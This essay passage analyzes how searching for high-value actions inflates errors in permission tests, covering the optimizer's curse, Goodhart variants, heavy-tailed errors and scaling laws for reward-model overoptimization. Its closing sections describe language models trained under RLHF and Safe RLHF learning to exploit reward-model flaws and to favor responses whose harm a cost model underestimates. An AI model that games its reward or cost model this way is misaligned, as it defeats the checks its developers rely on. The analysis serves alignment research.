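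How much this matters in practice depends on how often value and wrongness go together. We have some reason to expect them to do so where constraints matter most. People seldom prohibit things that nobody would gain from doing, and Nozick's constraints are meant to rule out actions that would otherwise serve an agent's goals well. A driver can save time by risking other people's lives, and a company can often save more tax with a scheme that comes closer to evasion. But these considerations don't show how strong the correlation is. The correlation that matters is the one among the options an agent actually considers, which may be quite different from the correlation among all the things it could do. One response is to limit the search itself, as *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) does by restricting how far an optimized policy may depart from a safe one.

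### When the best actions are also the safest

If more valuable options are also more likely to be permissible, ranking by value helps to find permissible ones. Restaurants may be an example, if those with the cleanest kitchens also attract the most customers. An investor who wants a profitable restaurant that meets the hygiene rules would then tend to avoid violations just by looking for profit.

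In the extreme case where value equals the true margin, the agent takes the passing action with the highest true margin, so it commits a violation only if some actions pass and all of them are prohibited. With $n$ options, the chance of this is $0.625^n - 0.5^n$, which is less than 1% for ten options and less than one in a million for thirty. The agent's value judgments act as a second test of permissibility, which is much more accurate than the first because the agent knows values exactly here.

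An agent could try to get a similar benefit by ranking options on estimated margin instead of value. *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* (2026) describes one such procedure, which generates 1,000 candidate solutions to a planning problem, tests them on a million simulated scenarios and selects the one that appears to satisfy the constraints most reliably. It warns that the winner is the candidate most likely to have been lucky in the test, so its apparent reliability needs a correction for the number of candidates.

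That is the optimizer's curse applied to the margin. In the model, the agent overestimates the chosen action's margin by an average of 1.09 with ten options and 1.44 with thirty, compared with 0.56 for a passing action picked at random. But the violation rate is only about $1/(n+1)$, or 9% with ten options and 3% with thirty. This is because, for any given estimate, the chance that the true margin is negative equals the chance that a new draw from the same bell curve as the estimates would exceed it. For the highest of $n$ estimates, this is the chance that a new draw would be the highest of $n+1$.

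An agent that searches for the action that looks safest can badly overestimate its chosen action's margin and still rarely do anything prohibited. When it searches for the most valuable action instead, and more valuable actions tend to be more wrong, the overestimates concentrate on actions whose true margins are negative. A company that cares about both profit and the law might therefore be much safer choosing the most clearly legal of several adequately profitable plans than the most profitable of several that appear legal. It would give up some profit, and it would still need to know roughly how noisy its legal advice is, because the noisiest estimates tend to rank highest.

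### One mistake that makes an action look both better and safer

So far, the agent has known each option's value. In reality, it often has to estimate value and permissibility together, and a single mistake can affect both estimates. Suppose Gary's mechanic thinks some tires grip the road much better than they do. A car with these tires will seem faster to him, because he expects it to corner well, and safer, because he expects it to stop quickly. The cars he overrates most for speed are then the ones he is most likely to wrongly pass as safe.

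This can raise the violation rate even if speed and danger are actually unrelated. Suppose, in the same model, that all the options are equally valuable and seem to differ in value only because the error in the estimated margin also enters the estimate of value. Ranking the options by estimated value then ranks them by that error, so the agent chooses the passing action whose margin it has overestimated the most.

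The violation rate is then about 44% with ten options and 48% with thirty, and it approaches 50% as the number grows. That limit is the share of all the options that are prohibited, so it would be lower if fewer were. The rate approaches this share because, with enough options, the chosen action's error is so large that the action would have passed the test whether or not it was permitted. If the options also differed in true value, and this was unrelated to their margins, the rate would rise more slowly toward the same limit. But if the prohibited options are truly more valuable, the rate can exceed their share, because the agent then has a real reason to prefer them as well as a mistaken one.

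The harm here comes from using one judge for both steps. If a different mechanic, with unrelated errors, estimated the cars' speed, ranking by his estimates would leave the violation rate at 25% in this example. Arbuzov makes a similar point about hiring and peer review, where an evaluator who judges at two stages brings the same bias to both. He distinguishes bias, which stays with an evaluator, from noise, which varies from one judgment to the next. A second interview by the same person can average out some of the noise, but it repeats the bias. Having someone else do the second interview helps only to the extent that they don't share the bias.

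A chosen option can look too good in two respects even without a shared mistake. Eliasson and Fosgerau ran simulations in which they drew the errors in costs and benefits separately and approved projects by the ratio between the two. The approved projects cost more than forecast and delivered less. When they chose one project in ten from a longer list, with errors of 40%, the forecasts underestimated costs by nearly 40% and overestimated benefits by nearly 30%. Someone who saw only the approved projects might blame both errors on a single overoptimistic forecaster. Telling the two explanations apart would require checking the errors before selection, for instance by having the mechanic inspect a random sample of cars whose speed and accident rates were already known.

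Comparing several ratings of the same option is less informative, because it shows how much the ratings vary but doesn't reveal mistakes that all the raters share. *Assessing quality of selection procedures* therefore treats the rate of wrong acceptances calculated from disagreement between raters as a lower bound. If Gary estimated the mechanic's noise from repeated inspections and calculated that a quarter of the passing cars were dangerous, the true share could be higher, since every inspection would repeat the mistake about tires.

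A model with a good record on past data can still greatly overstate what the decisions based on it will achieve. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs such a case, in which the model's predictions have a small average error and the model hardly changes when re-estimated from another sample. Splitting the data, so that one part guides the choice and another evaluates it, would reliably reproduce the overstatement. An independent second estimate can correct for noise, as it did when Gary took his chosen car to another unbiased mechanic. But a mechanic who learned his trade from the first one and shares his belief about tires will probably pass the car too.

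## Errors about one shared line and errors about each action

The mechanic in the earlier examples made a separate mistake about every car, so looking at more cars exposed Gary to more mistakes. An agent may instead know exactly what each action involves and be unsure only where the line is. It then makes the same error about every action, and searching longer cannot turn up a bigger error.

### One line in an uncertain place

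Suppose Gary is driving in a country with a single speed limit that no sign displays. His best estimate is 80 km/h, and his uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. His speedometer is exact, and the faster he drives, the better for him. (This example and the calculations below are illustrations for bell-shaped errors, not published findings.) If $L$ is the limit, $\hat L$ his estimate and $x_i$ one of the speeds he could choose, he overestimates his margin by

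$$(\hat L - x_i) - (L - x_i) = \hat L - L ,$$

which is the same at every speed.

If Gary drives at his estimate of 80, he breaks the limit whenever it is lower than he thinks, which is half the time. Giving him more speeds to choose from cannot push the violation rate above 50%, because it can only bring him closer to his estimate. If his car could do only 60 or 90, he would drive at 60 and rarely break the limit. To bring the rate down to 5%, he needs a safety margin of 1.645 standard deviations, or about 16 km/h, so he drives at just under 64.

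Gary drives at the highest speed he thinks is permitted, but this choice doesn't favor overestimates of the limit. He would do the same whether his estimate was too high or too low, so his error still averages zero. The satisficer's curse would return if his only options were to drive at one fixed speed or stay at home.

The 5% is right only if Gary's uncertainty is calibrated over some group of cases, here the countries where he has to guess. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, analyze a method that doesn't assume a bell curve. Suppose Gary has guessed the limit in 99 earlier countries and later learned how far off he was. If the new country is in effect another random draw from the same group, his new overestimate is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100. It has a 5% chance of being among the five largest,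 so he can use the fifth-largest of his 99 past overestimates as his safety margin. The 5% is an average over all the records he might have had, and with any particular record the real violation rate would typically differ from it by about two percentage points.

A number of standard deviations does not by itself correspond to a stated tolerance for violations. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* criticizes such margins for this reason. Here 1.645 means 5% because the errors follow a bell curve and Gary has only one limit to estimate.

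The drawback of a shared error is that it repeats. If Gary makes twenty trips in the same country with his 5% safety margin, there is a 5% chance that he breaks the limit on all twenty and a 95% chance that he never does. If he made each trip in a different country, with a new error each time, he would still average one violation in twenty trips, but the chance of at least one would be 64%. The same paper has a similar example about budgets. A strategy costs either 0 or 1 at each of ten stages, with equal probability, and the budget is 9. The strategy overruns about once in a thousand times if a separate coin flip sets each cost, but half the time if one flip sets all ten, although the average cost at each stage is the same in both cases.

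### Thirty separate limits

Now suppose thirty roads lead to Gary's destination, each with its own speed limit. All the limits are actually 80, but his estimates of them have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10. He takes the road with the highest estimated limit because he thinks he is allowed to drive fastest there.

The highest of the thirty estimates will average about 100, an overestimate of about 2 standard deviations, in line with the figure for thirty options in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*. If Gary keeps his old safety margin and drives 16 km/h below the estimate, he will average 84. The margin is large enough only if none of the thirty errors exceeds 1.645 standard deviations, so it fails with probability

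$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 0.79 .$$

To get the violation rate back to 5%, each of the thirty errors must stay within the safety margin with probability $0.95^{1/30}$, or about 99.83%. That requires a margin of 2.93 standard deviations, so Gary would have to drive 29 km/h below his estimate, at about 71 km/h on average. The margin grows slowly with the number of roads, and a thousand roads would require about 3.9 standard deviations.

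Gary's estimates are no worse calibrated than before. On 95% of the roads, the limit is no more than 16 km/h below his estimate. But he does not choose roads at random, and the same is true of only 21% of the roads he chooses. If he had known that all the limits were equal, he could have averaged his thirty estimates and reduced the error to less than 2 km/h.

Equal true limits are the worst case, just as equal true values were for the options in Smith and Winkler's example. If the true limits varied from road to road with a standard deviation of 10, the old safety margin would fail about 40% of the time instead of 79%. It would also fail about 40% of the time if the limits were equal but half the variance of Gary's errors came from one guidebook he consulted for every road. In both cases, he would still need a safety margin of about 2.8 standard deviations to cut the failure rate to 5%.

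Moral uncertainty can take either form. An agent may know exactly how likely each action is to kill someone but be unsure how much risk is permissible, in which case its uncertainty is about one threshold that applies to every action. Or it may know the permissible risk and have to estimate the danger of each action separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that different constraints may have different risk thresholds, which would be an intermediate case. An agent that can choose which constraint to risk violating may choose the one whose threshold it has set too high.

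### One line with many dimensions

A single rule can also contain many uncertain quantities. Suppose a regulator caps the total harm from a factory's emissions, and the company has to estimate how harmful each of twenty pollutants is. It can change the mix by emitting more of some and less of others. Let $e$ be the list of amounts by which it underestimates the twenty harms, each with standard deviation $s$, and let $u$ be a change in the mix, scaled to length 1. The company then overestimates its remaining room under the cap by $e \cdot u$. If it fixed the change in advance, this error would have a standard deviation of $s$, just as if there were only one line.

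But the company can choose the change after making its estimates. If none of the changes truly affects the total harm, the one that seems to leave the most room is the one that points in the same direction as the errors:

$$\max_{\lVert u\rVert = 1} e \cdot u \;=\; \lVert e \rVert \;\approx\; s\sqrt{d} ,$$

where $d$ is the number of pollutants. For twenty pollutants, the average overestimate is about $4.4s$. The largest of twenty separate errors would average only $1.9s$. The company does worse because it can combine its mistakes, emitting a little more of everything it thinks too harmless and a little less of everything it thinks too harmful. If it could only scale all its emissions up or down together, it would be back to a single error.

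The learning method in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) has to allow for this. It repeatedly chooses actions under a linear limit that is unknown in advance. To stay within the limit, it uses a cautious estimate whose allowance for error grows with $\sqrt{d}$, and it follows only a policy already known to be safe until its uncertainty is small enough.

Dimensions matter in a similar way when the agent has seen too few situations. O'Sullivan and colleagues consider a planner who sets $d$ adjustable quantities as favorably as possible while satisfying the constraints from $m$ randomly sampled situations. For convex problems (roughly, those in which any mixture of two acceptable plans is also acceptable), the chance that the plan fails in a new situation averages at most

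$$\frac{d}{m+1} .$$

This follows from adding the new situation to the sample and finding the best plan for all $m+1$ situations. At most $d$ of them determine that plan, and removing the others would not change it. The old plan fails only if the new situation is one of those $d$. The new situation is as likely as any other to be among them, so the chance of failure is at most $d/(m+1)$. With 99 sampled situations, a planner who adjusts one quantity faces a 1% chance of failure, while one who adjusts twenty may face 20%.

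The number of possible plans grows even faster when each plan combines several yes-or-no choices. Forty such choices make about a trillion possible plans. *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* notes that an earlier guarantee required impractically large samples because it had to cover every unacceptable plan that might look acceptable.

### Sharp and gradual wrongness

So far, breaking the limit by 1 km/h has counted as much as breaking it by 50. Some wrongs are like that, but others get worse the further an agent goes past the line. This difference affects how far an agent should stay from an uncertain line if it weighs how bad crossing would be against what it gains by going further.

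Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, studied this problem for companies that must act before a court decides what the law required. One of their examples is a railroad whose sparks can set fire to neighboring fields. If the court finds that the railroad took too much risk, it may make the railroad pay for all the damage, so the cost jumps as soon as the railroad crosses the line. Or it may charge only for the harm beyond what a lawful level of risk would have caused, so the cost starts at zero and grows.

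Applied to a single uncertain line, their reasoning gives a simple formula for each kind of cost. Measure distance in standard deviations and let the agent gain 1 unit of value for each standard deviation further it goes. Let $k$ be its safety margin and $C$ the cost. If crossing costs a fixed amount $C$, the agent wants to maximize

$$-k - C\,\Phi(-k), \qquad \text{so it sets} \qquad C\,\phi(k) = 1 .$$

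A slightly larger safety margin would avoid the fixed penalty only if the line lay in the narrow strip the agent had just given up, so the benefit depends on the height of the bell curve there. With $C = 100$, that height must be 0.01, which occurs at about $k = 2.7$.

If crossing costs $C$ for every standard deviation past the line, a slightly larger safety margin saves something whenever the agent is past it, however far. The saving therefore depends on the whole probability of a violation, and the agent sets

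$$C\,\Phi(-k) = 1 .$$

With $C = 100$, this probability must be 1%, so $k$ is about 2.3. The agent can go closer to the line because most crossings would be slight. When it does cross, it overshoots by about a third of a standard deviation on average, so the average loss is 34 instead of 100.

Selection adds about one standard deviation to both answers. The right-hand column below is for an agent that chooses the highest of thirty separately estimated limits, all truly equal:

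| Cost of crossing | Best safety margin, one shared line | Best safety margin, thirty separate limits |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 100 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| 100 per standard deviation past the line | 2.3 | 3.4 |

Uncertainty makes such an agent cautious only if the penalty is large enough, as it is in the table. With one shared line, a penalty of 2 per standard deviation, or a fixed penalty of about 2.5, would lead the agent to act exactly at its best estimate. A smaller penalty would lead it to go further.

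Calfee and Craswell measured caution against the level of risk that would be best for society. They found that a railroad that pays only for the excess harm will never be too careful and will usually be too careless, because it may escape liability. A railroad that pays for all the harm may be too careless or too careful. It can be too careful even if the court's mistakes are centered on the best level, because extra care also makes it less likely to pay anything.

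### Why a large enough gain can outbid a fixed cost

A safety margin of 2.7 is best only among choices near the line. If the loss from crossing is fixed, an agent that has certainly crossed gains more by going further and loses nothing extra. In the example, the agent would do better to ignore the line if it could go more than about 97 standard deviations past its estimate. Gary would have to drive at about 1,050 km/h to do this, but in other settings gains large enough to outweigh the loss may be much easier to find.

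The gradual penalty does not have this problem here, because each further standard deviation adds 100 to the penalty and only 1 to the gain. A large enough gain just past the line could still outweigh the penalty, but neither kind of gain can override a permission test.

In *Prices and Sanctions?*, Cooter distinguishes a price, which people pay for doing something permitted, from a sanction, which punishes them for doing something forbidden. Many people see a parking fine as the price of a convenience but do not see a fine for drunk driving that way. An agent that simply subtracts a fixed penalty for each violation treats every penalty like a parking fine.

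This also makes the agent's willingness to cross the line depend on its estimates of value. Suppose thirty plans would all certainly cross the line, which carries a fixed penalty of 100, and each is truly worth 80, so none is worth doing. If the agent's estimates of their value have a standard deviation of 20, at least one plan will appear to be worth more than 100 over 99% of the time. The best will look worth about 121, so the agent will expect to gain about 21 but will lose 20. A prohibition would have excluded all thirty plans regardless of their estimated value.

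Machine learning has a version of this dispute. Models are commonly trained on a weighted sum of their performance and their violations. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against this when a requirement is not negotiable. A language model trained this way may learn to give a few unsafe responses in exchange for being slightly more helpful, even if it should never give any. Lowering the weight on violations also relaxes the requirement and can pass for routine tuning, whereas changing a stated limit is visible.

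Sometimes no weight gives the best permitted solution. In one of their examples, the aim is to minimize $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ below some limit between 0 and 1. The best permitted $x$ is the one that puts $\sin x$ exactly at the limit. But minimizing $\cos x + c \sin x$, where $c$ is the weight, leads to $x = \pi/2$, which exceeds the limit, whenever $c$ is below 1, and to $x = 0$, which gives up all the gain, whenever $c$ is above 1. Ramirez and colleagues accept that weights suit softer preferences, and that a model that satisfies a constraint in training may still break it on new data.

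If a violation were infinitely bad, no gain could outweigh it, but the agent would then want an infinite safety margin, because it would have to reduce the probability of a violation whatever it had to give up. The alternative is to limit the value of the gains. Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, argue that absolutists can handle risk within ordinary expected utility theory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia explains how bounded gains make this possible. If saving any number of lives is worth at most 100 and killing an innocent person has a value of −1,000, no number of lives saved can justify a certain killing. But a large enough number can justify a risk of up to 10%, so the acceptable probability of a violation still depends on what the agent stands to gain.

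Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn (2024), in *Absolutism and its Limits*, argue that such bounds create many problems. The encyclopedia mentions one of them, extreme aversion to risk near the upper bound. If the bound is 100, an agent that could already save enough people to be worth 99 would refuse to risk even a small part of that value for a good chance of saving a thousand times as many people, because the additional lives could add at most 1 in total.

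## When the chosen action is unlike the cases used to judge permission

In the calculations so far, the agent judges unusual actions as accurately as ordinary ones. But people and models learn what is permitted mostly from familiar cases, and a search for the most valuable action can select one very unlike them. The agent's judgment may then be unreliable for the action it chooses, even if it is accurate in almost all other cases.

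### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

Goodhart's law, from the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. Two of them, the regressional and extremal forms, need only selection, without anyone gaming the measure or interfering with its causes.

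Let $G$ be the true goal and $M$ the measure. Regressional Goodhart occurs when the measure is the goal plus random error:

$$M = G + \text{normal}(\mu, \sigma^2).$$

This is the effect that makes the agent overestimate the margins of passing actions, and no inexact measure can avoid it.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection moves to cases where the old relation between measure and goal breaks down. One possible reason is that the measure is too simple. In state $s$,

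$$M(s) = G(s) + G'(s),$$

where $G'(s)$ is whatever the simplification gets wrong. It may be tiny in all the states anyone has observed and large elsewhere, as when an analyst fits a straight line to a relation that only curves outside the observed range. The other possible reason is a change of regime, where the relation itself differs beyond some point $a$:

$$G = \begin{cases} M + x & \text{if } M \le a \\ M + y & \text{if } M > a. \end{cases}$$

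Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than its design allows.

In their set-up, a regulator chooses a threshold $c$ and permits the states in which $M(s) \ge c$. If $M$ is the estimated margin, $G$ the true margin and $c$ zero, this is the test Gary applies to his cars. His ranking by value can then lead him to the states where $M$ is wrong.

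### A mechanic who is right about every ordinary car

Suppose Gary's new mechanic judges cars by their brakes. For ordinary cars, his estimates are exactly right. But one car in a thousand is a converted racing car with superb brakes. He expects it to cause 2 accidents per 100,000 trips, but it causes 22 because it is unstable at high speed. The limit is 10, so he estimates its margin at +8 when it is −12.

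No number of tests on ordinary cars will reveal this, because the mechanic's error on each of them is zero. If his readings also contained random noise, more tests would average it out and make him look even more accurate.

A test on a random sample of all cars would probably miss the problem, since a sample of 100 would contain no racing car about 90% of the time. Even across every car in the country, the mechanic's average overestimate is only 0.02 accidents per 100,000 trips, because racing cars are rare and so count for little in the average.

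The mechanic passes racing cars, and they are faster than any other car, so Gary chooses one whenever he finds one. If he considers ten cars, he has a 1% chance of choosing a racing car. With 1,000 cars the chance is 63%, and with 3,000 it is 95%. In the earlier examples, prohibited actions got through only because of noise. Here the mechanic's judgments have no noise and are right 99.9% of the time, but relying on them still leads Gary to a dangerous car almost every time he searches widely.

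### An accurate model that recommends a worthless action

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* proves a general version of this result. Its simplest case has one choice, a number $t$ between 0 and 1, which could be the dose of a drug. The true benefit rises in a straight line from 0 to a peak of $y_{\max}$ at dose $t_0$, then falls in a straight line to 0 at dose 1. An analyst has unlimited data without noise, from patients who received random doses, and fits a straight line through the origin. The slope that minimizes the squared error is

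$$\hat\beta = \frac{E[t\,f(t)]}{E[t^2]} = \frac{(1+t_0)\,y_{\max}}{2},$$

where $f(t)$ is the true benefit. Because the line slopes upward, the model recommends the highest dose. It predicts a benefit of $(1+t_0)\,y_{\max}/2$, and the true benefit is zero.

If the peak is 100 at dose 0.99, the model predicts a benefit of 99.5 at the highest dose, but its typical error over all the past doses is only about 6. The mean squared error is at most $(1-t_0)\,y_{\max}^2/3$, so moving the peak closer to dose 1 makes the model more accurate on past data without improving its recommendation. If $1-t_0$ equals $1/y_{\max}^3$, raising $y_{\max}$ increases the overstatement without limit while the mean squared error shrinks toward zero.

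Splitting the data doesn't help, because with unlimited data both halves give the same model.

The paper also counts the model as calibrated because it is so accurate. The model is calibrated on average over past doses, but not near the dose it recommends. For the highest 10% of doses, it predicts an average benefit of about 94.5 and the true average is about 91, a gap that might well pass a routine check. For the highest 1%, it predicts 99 and the true average is 50.

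The theorem is about value, but the same example works for permission. Suppose the curve describes how safe each dose is, the rule requires a safety score of at least 50, and higher doses are more valuable. The agent will choose the highest dose, believing that its safety margin is +49.5 when it is actually −50.

### Why sparse data matter

The analyst's mistake was to fit a straight line to a relationship that wasn't straight, but the paper's second example shows that the problem can remain even when the model is of the right kind. An agency assigns refugees to city A or city B. Each refugee has a characteristic $x$, which averages zero and improves their prospects of work by $b$ per unit, equally in both cities, so changing who goes where doesn't improve employment overall.

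Nearly all past refugees went to B, so the data barely show whether $x$ helps everywhere or only in B. The analyst uses ridge regression, a standard method that keeps a model's coefficients small unless the data demand otherwise. It divides the effect evenly, attributing $b/2$ to $x$ in any city and another $b/2$ to $x$ in B. Predictions for B are then correct. For A, the model predicts $bx/2$ when the truth is $bx$, so a refugee with a negative $x$ appears to be better off there. The model sends all such refugees to A and promises an average gain of

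$$\frac{b}{2\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.2\,b$$

per refugee, none of which is real. The paper proves that as the sample grows and the share of past refugees sent to A shrinks, the model's average error can fall to zero while this false gain stays. Ridge regression is itself a form of shrinkage. It pulls estimates toward a default where data are thin, which reduces noise, but in this case it creates the error that the policy goes on to select.

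Sparse data allow an accurate model to be very wrong about the action it recommends. An error confined to 1% of past cases hardly affects the model's average error, but it applies in full if the chosen action belongs to that 1%. With very little data, a model's results would vary widely from sample to sample and nobody would trust them. With a huge amount, the analyst could check the recommended action directly against similar past cases. According to the paper, the situation in between is the most dangerous, because there are enough data to make the model look good but too few to check what it recommends.

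A simulation of refugee placement illustrates this middle range. It had 43 locations and 33,000 past refugees whose characteristics resembled those of real refugees in the United States, and no assignment could raise the overall employment rate. The models nevertheless predicted gains of around 60%. Inverse probability weighting counts only the refugees who happened to go where the new policy would have sent them, and gives more weight to the less likely matches. Its estimates were right on average, but with so many locations, few refugees matched, and the estimates varied too much to show that the predicted gain was false.

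Published studies using the same kind of model had estimated gains of 22% to 75%. The simulation shows that the method would have produced these estimates whether or not the gains were real, but it doesn't show that the gains are false. Some of the same researchers have since produced new estimates that don't rely on a model's predictions, and these support real gains.

### Rare but enormous errors

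Errors can also do damage because a few of them are enormous. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, and light-tailed otherwise. The bell curve is light-tailed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show how much depends on this difference. Let an option's estimate be $V + X$, where $V$ is its true value and $X$ is an independent error. If $X$ is heavy-tailed and the tail of $V$ is sufficiently lighter, then, under mild conditions,

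$$\lim_{t\to\infty} E[V \mid X + V \ge t] = E[V].$$

An agent that accepts only options with extremely high estimates may do no better on average than one that picks at random. But if extreme errors are rare enough, as they are with a bell curve, and the true value $V$ has no upper limit, the average $V$ of the accepted options grows without limit as the threshold for acceptance rises, even though they tend to be overestimated.

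The same distinction matters for a permission test. The next table is an illustration, not a published result. In it, the true margins follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and both kinds of error have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.73. For any $x$ above 1, the size of a heavy-tailed error exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$, and the error is equally likely to be positive or negative.

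| Estimated margin required to pass | Prohibited share of passing actions, bell-shaped errors | Prohibited share of passing actions, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 41% |
| 3 | 14% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 38% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 49% |

A stricter test is always safer when errors are bell-shaped, but when they are heavy-tailed, tightening the test beyond some point makes it less safe. In this example, almost no action has a true margin as large as 10, but one error in 2,000 is larger than that. An estimated margin above 10 is therefore almost always due to a rare, large error and provides little information about the action. Half of all actions in the example are prohibited, and so are nearly half of those that pass an extremely strict test.

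Limiting how far a system departs from its usual behavior may not prevent this. Developers often measure the departure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if every output is as likely as before and grows as the probabilities change. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the estimated reward is heavy-tailed, then for any reward level and any KL limit above zero, some policy has an average estimated reward above that level and stays within the limit. Such a policy behaves as usual nearly all the time but very occasionally produces an output with an enormous estimated reward. Capping the reward would rule this out, although a trading system with capped rewards, for example, would have no incentive to avoid very large losses.

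### Errors that depend on the true value

The reassuring result for light-tailed errors assumes that the error is independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the estimates are unbiased at every true value and strong selection still fails. True values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Options worth between −1 and 1 have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other options have no error at all. A very high estimate then almost always belongs to a mediocre option with a lucky error, so the average true value of the selected options never grows without limit. (Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0. It is actually 1, because selection still favors the best of the mediocre options.)

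Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, work out what happens when the goal $G$ and the error together follow a bell-shaped distribution but are correlated. If $a$ is the variance of the goal, $b$ the variance of the error and $c$ their covariance, then for a high threshold $m$,

$$E[G \mid M > m] \approx \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\; m .$$

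If the goal varies more than the error, the fraction is positive and selection keeps improving the goal, whatever the correlation. They conclude that dependence does not change the outcome when the goal and the error are both light-tailed, but Kwa and colleagues' example shows that this is not true of light-tailed errors in general.

The formula also shows how selection can go wrong when the error varies more than the goal. With $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and $c = -1.5$, the fraction is −0.25, so each extra point on the measure means a quarter of a point less of the goal. This would happen if a mechanic overrated the most dangerous cars the most. Gary would then be worse off the higher he set the standard, even though no single error was extremely large.

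El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when further optimization of the measure is useless and strong when it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the error distribution determines which form applies. But a lighter tail isn't always safer. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second example, large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal. Selection then drives the goal toward its minimum, and the goal falls faster when the tail is lighter.

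An agent would therefore like to know the tail of its errors and how they depend on the truth. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that a general-purpose AI cannot know this in advance, because nobody can write down the true goal and so nobody can measure how far the training objective departs from it. They conclude that harmful over-optimization is a plausible default and that developers should limit optimization on principle. Their argument that the tail can't be known in advance is stronger than the conclusions they draw from it. An agent that doesn't know the tail can't rule out harmful over-optimization, but that doesn't make it likely, and experiments can provide at least some evidence about it.

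### What happens when language models optimize a learned score

Some of this evidence comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models. Developers fit a reward model to people's judgments about which of two responses is better, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They replaced the human judges with a fixed "gold" reward model so that they could compare the score being optimized with the true score. As optimization continued, the true score rose and then fell. Adding a penalty for KL divergence produced no measurable gain in true score at a given divergence.

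If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the true score gained follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. The gain is largest at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and has vanished completely at $e$, or about 2.7, times that distance. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the same formula fits methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model.

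Heavy-tailed errors could explain the decline, but Kwa and colleagues found little sign of them. Two open reward models scored tens of thousands of token sequences, some random and some written by a language model, and the distributions of scores were mostly consistent with light tails. Kwa and colleagues think a likelier explanation is that the errors depend on the true value, because responses that exploit a flaw in the reward model tend to have features that people dislike. They acknowledge that the reward models in the 2022 experiments may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

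More data postpone the decline, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons judged by a much larger model. They then picked the highest-scoring of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The best true score they could reach grew roughly as

$$\sqrt{\log M},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons. If the gain is proportional to this, 500 times as much data increases it by only about 40%. A curve based on $\log M$ fits nearly as well in many of the tests, but growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ clearly does not fit. Their theory also implies that the permitted KL divergence should grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data, since optimizing further risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

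These experiments have no permission test, only a score to maximize. Safe RLHF adds something close to one by training a second model, the cost model, on people's judgments of which responses are harmful. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) states the resulting problem as

$$\max_\pi \; E[r(x,y)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad E[c(x,y)] \le \tau ,$$

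where $\pi$ is the language model's policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the policy it started from, $r$ the learned reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $c$ the learned cost and $\tau$ the limit. This resembles Gary's rule, with a learned model in place of the mechanic. One difference is that the limit applies to the average cost. On a scale where costs above zero are harmful and the limit is zero, one response with a cost of 9 and nine responses with a cost of −1 would satisfy it.

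The other difficulty is that the reward and the cost are both learned estimates. A language model trained to maximize reward within the cost limit will tend to favor responses whose harmfulness the cost model underestimates, particularly if helpful responses are also more likely to be harmful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the trained model meets the limit. A cost model can also overestimate harm. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) considers a cost model that already scores a safe response as safe and an unsafe one as unsafe. The training method still imposes a large penalty, which can lead the cost model to score safe responses as more harmful than they are.

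### When noise makes a planner too cautious

An experiment with a simulated moving body shows errors of both kinds. Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Entropy Optimization with Prioritized Constraints*, built a planner that samples 1,200 possible paths, filters out those that break a limit and keeps the best 24. It then samples new paths similar to those and repeats the process ten times. In one test, the body had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or leaving a square area. The researchers introduced different errors into the planner's information and ran each version five times:

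| Planner's information | Reached the goal? | Smallest true distance from the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Yes | 0.67 |
| Margins learned from the whole area | Yes | 0.68 |
| Margins learned from half the area | No | 0.61 |
| Exact margins plus random noise | No | 1.00 |
| Exact margins, wrong speed in the model of motion | Yes | −0.27 |

A negative distance means the body entered the obstacle. With noisy margins, the planner stayed farther from the obstacle than necessary and never reached the goal. With exact margins and a wrong model of its own motion, it broke limits in three of the five runs.

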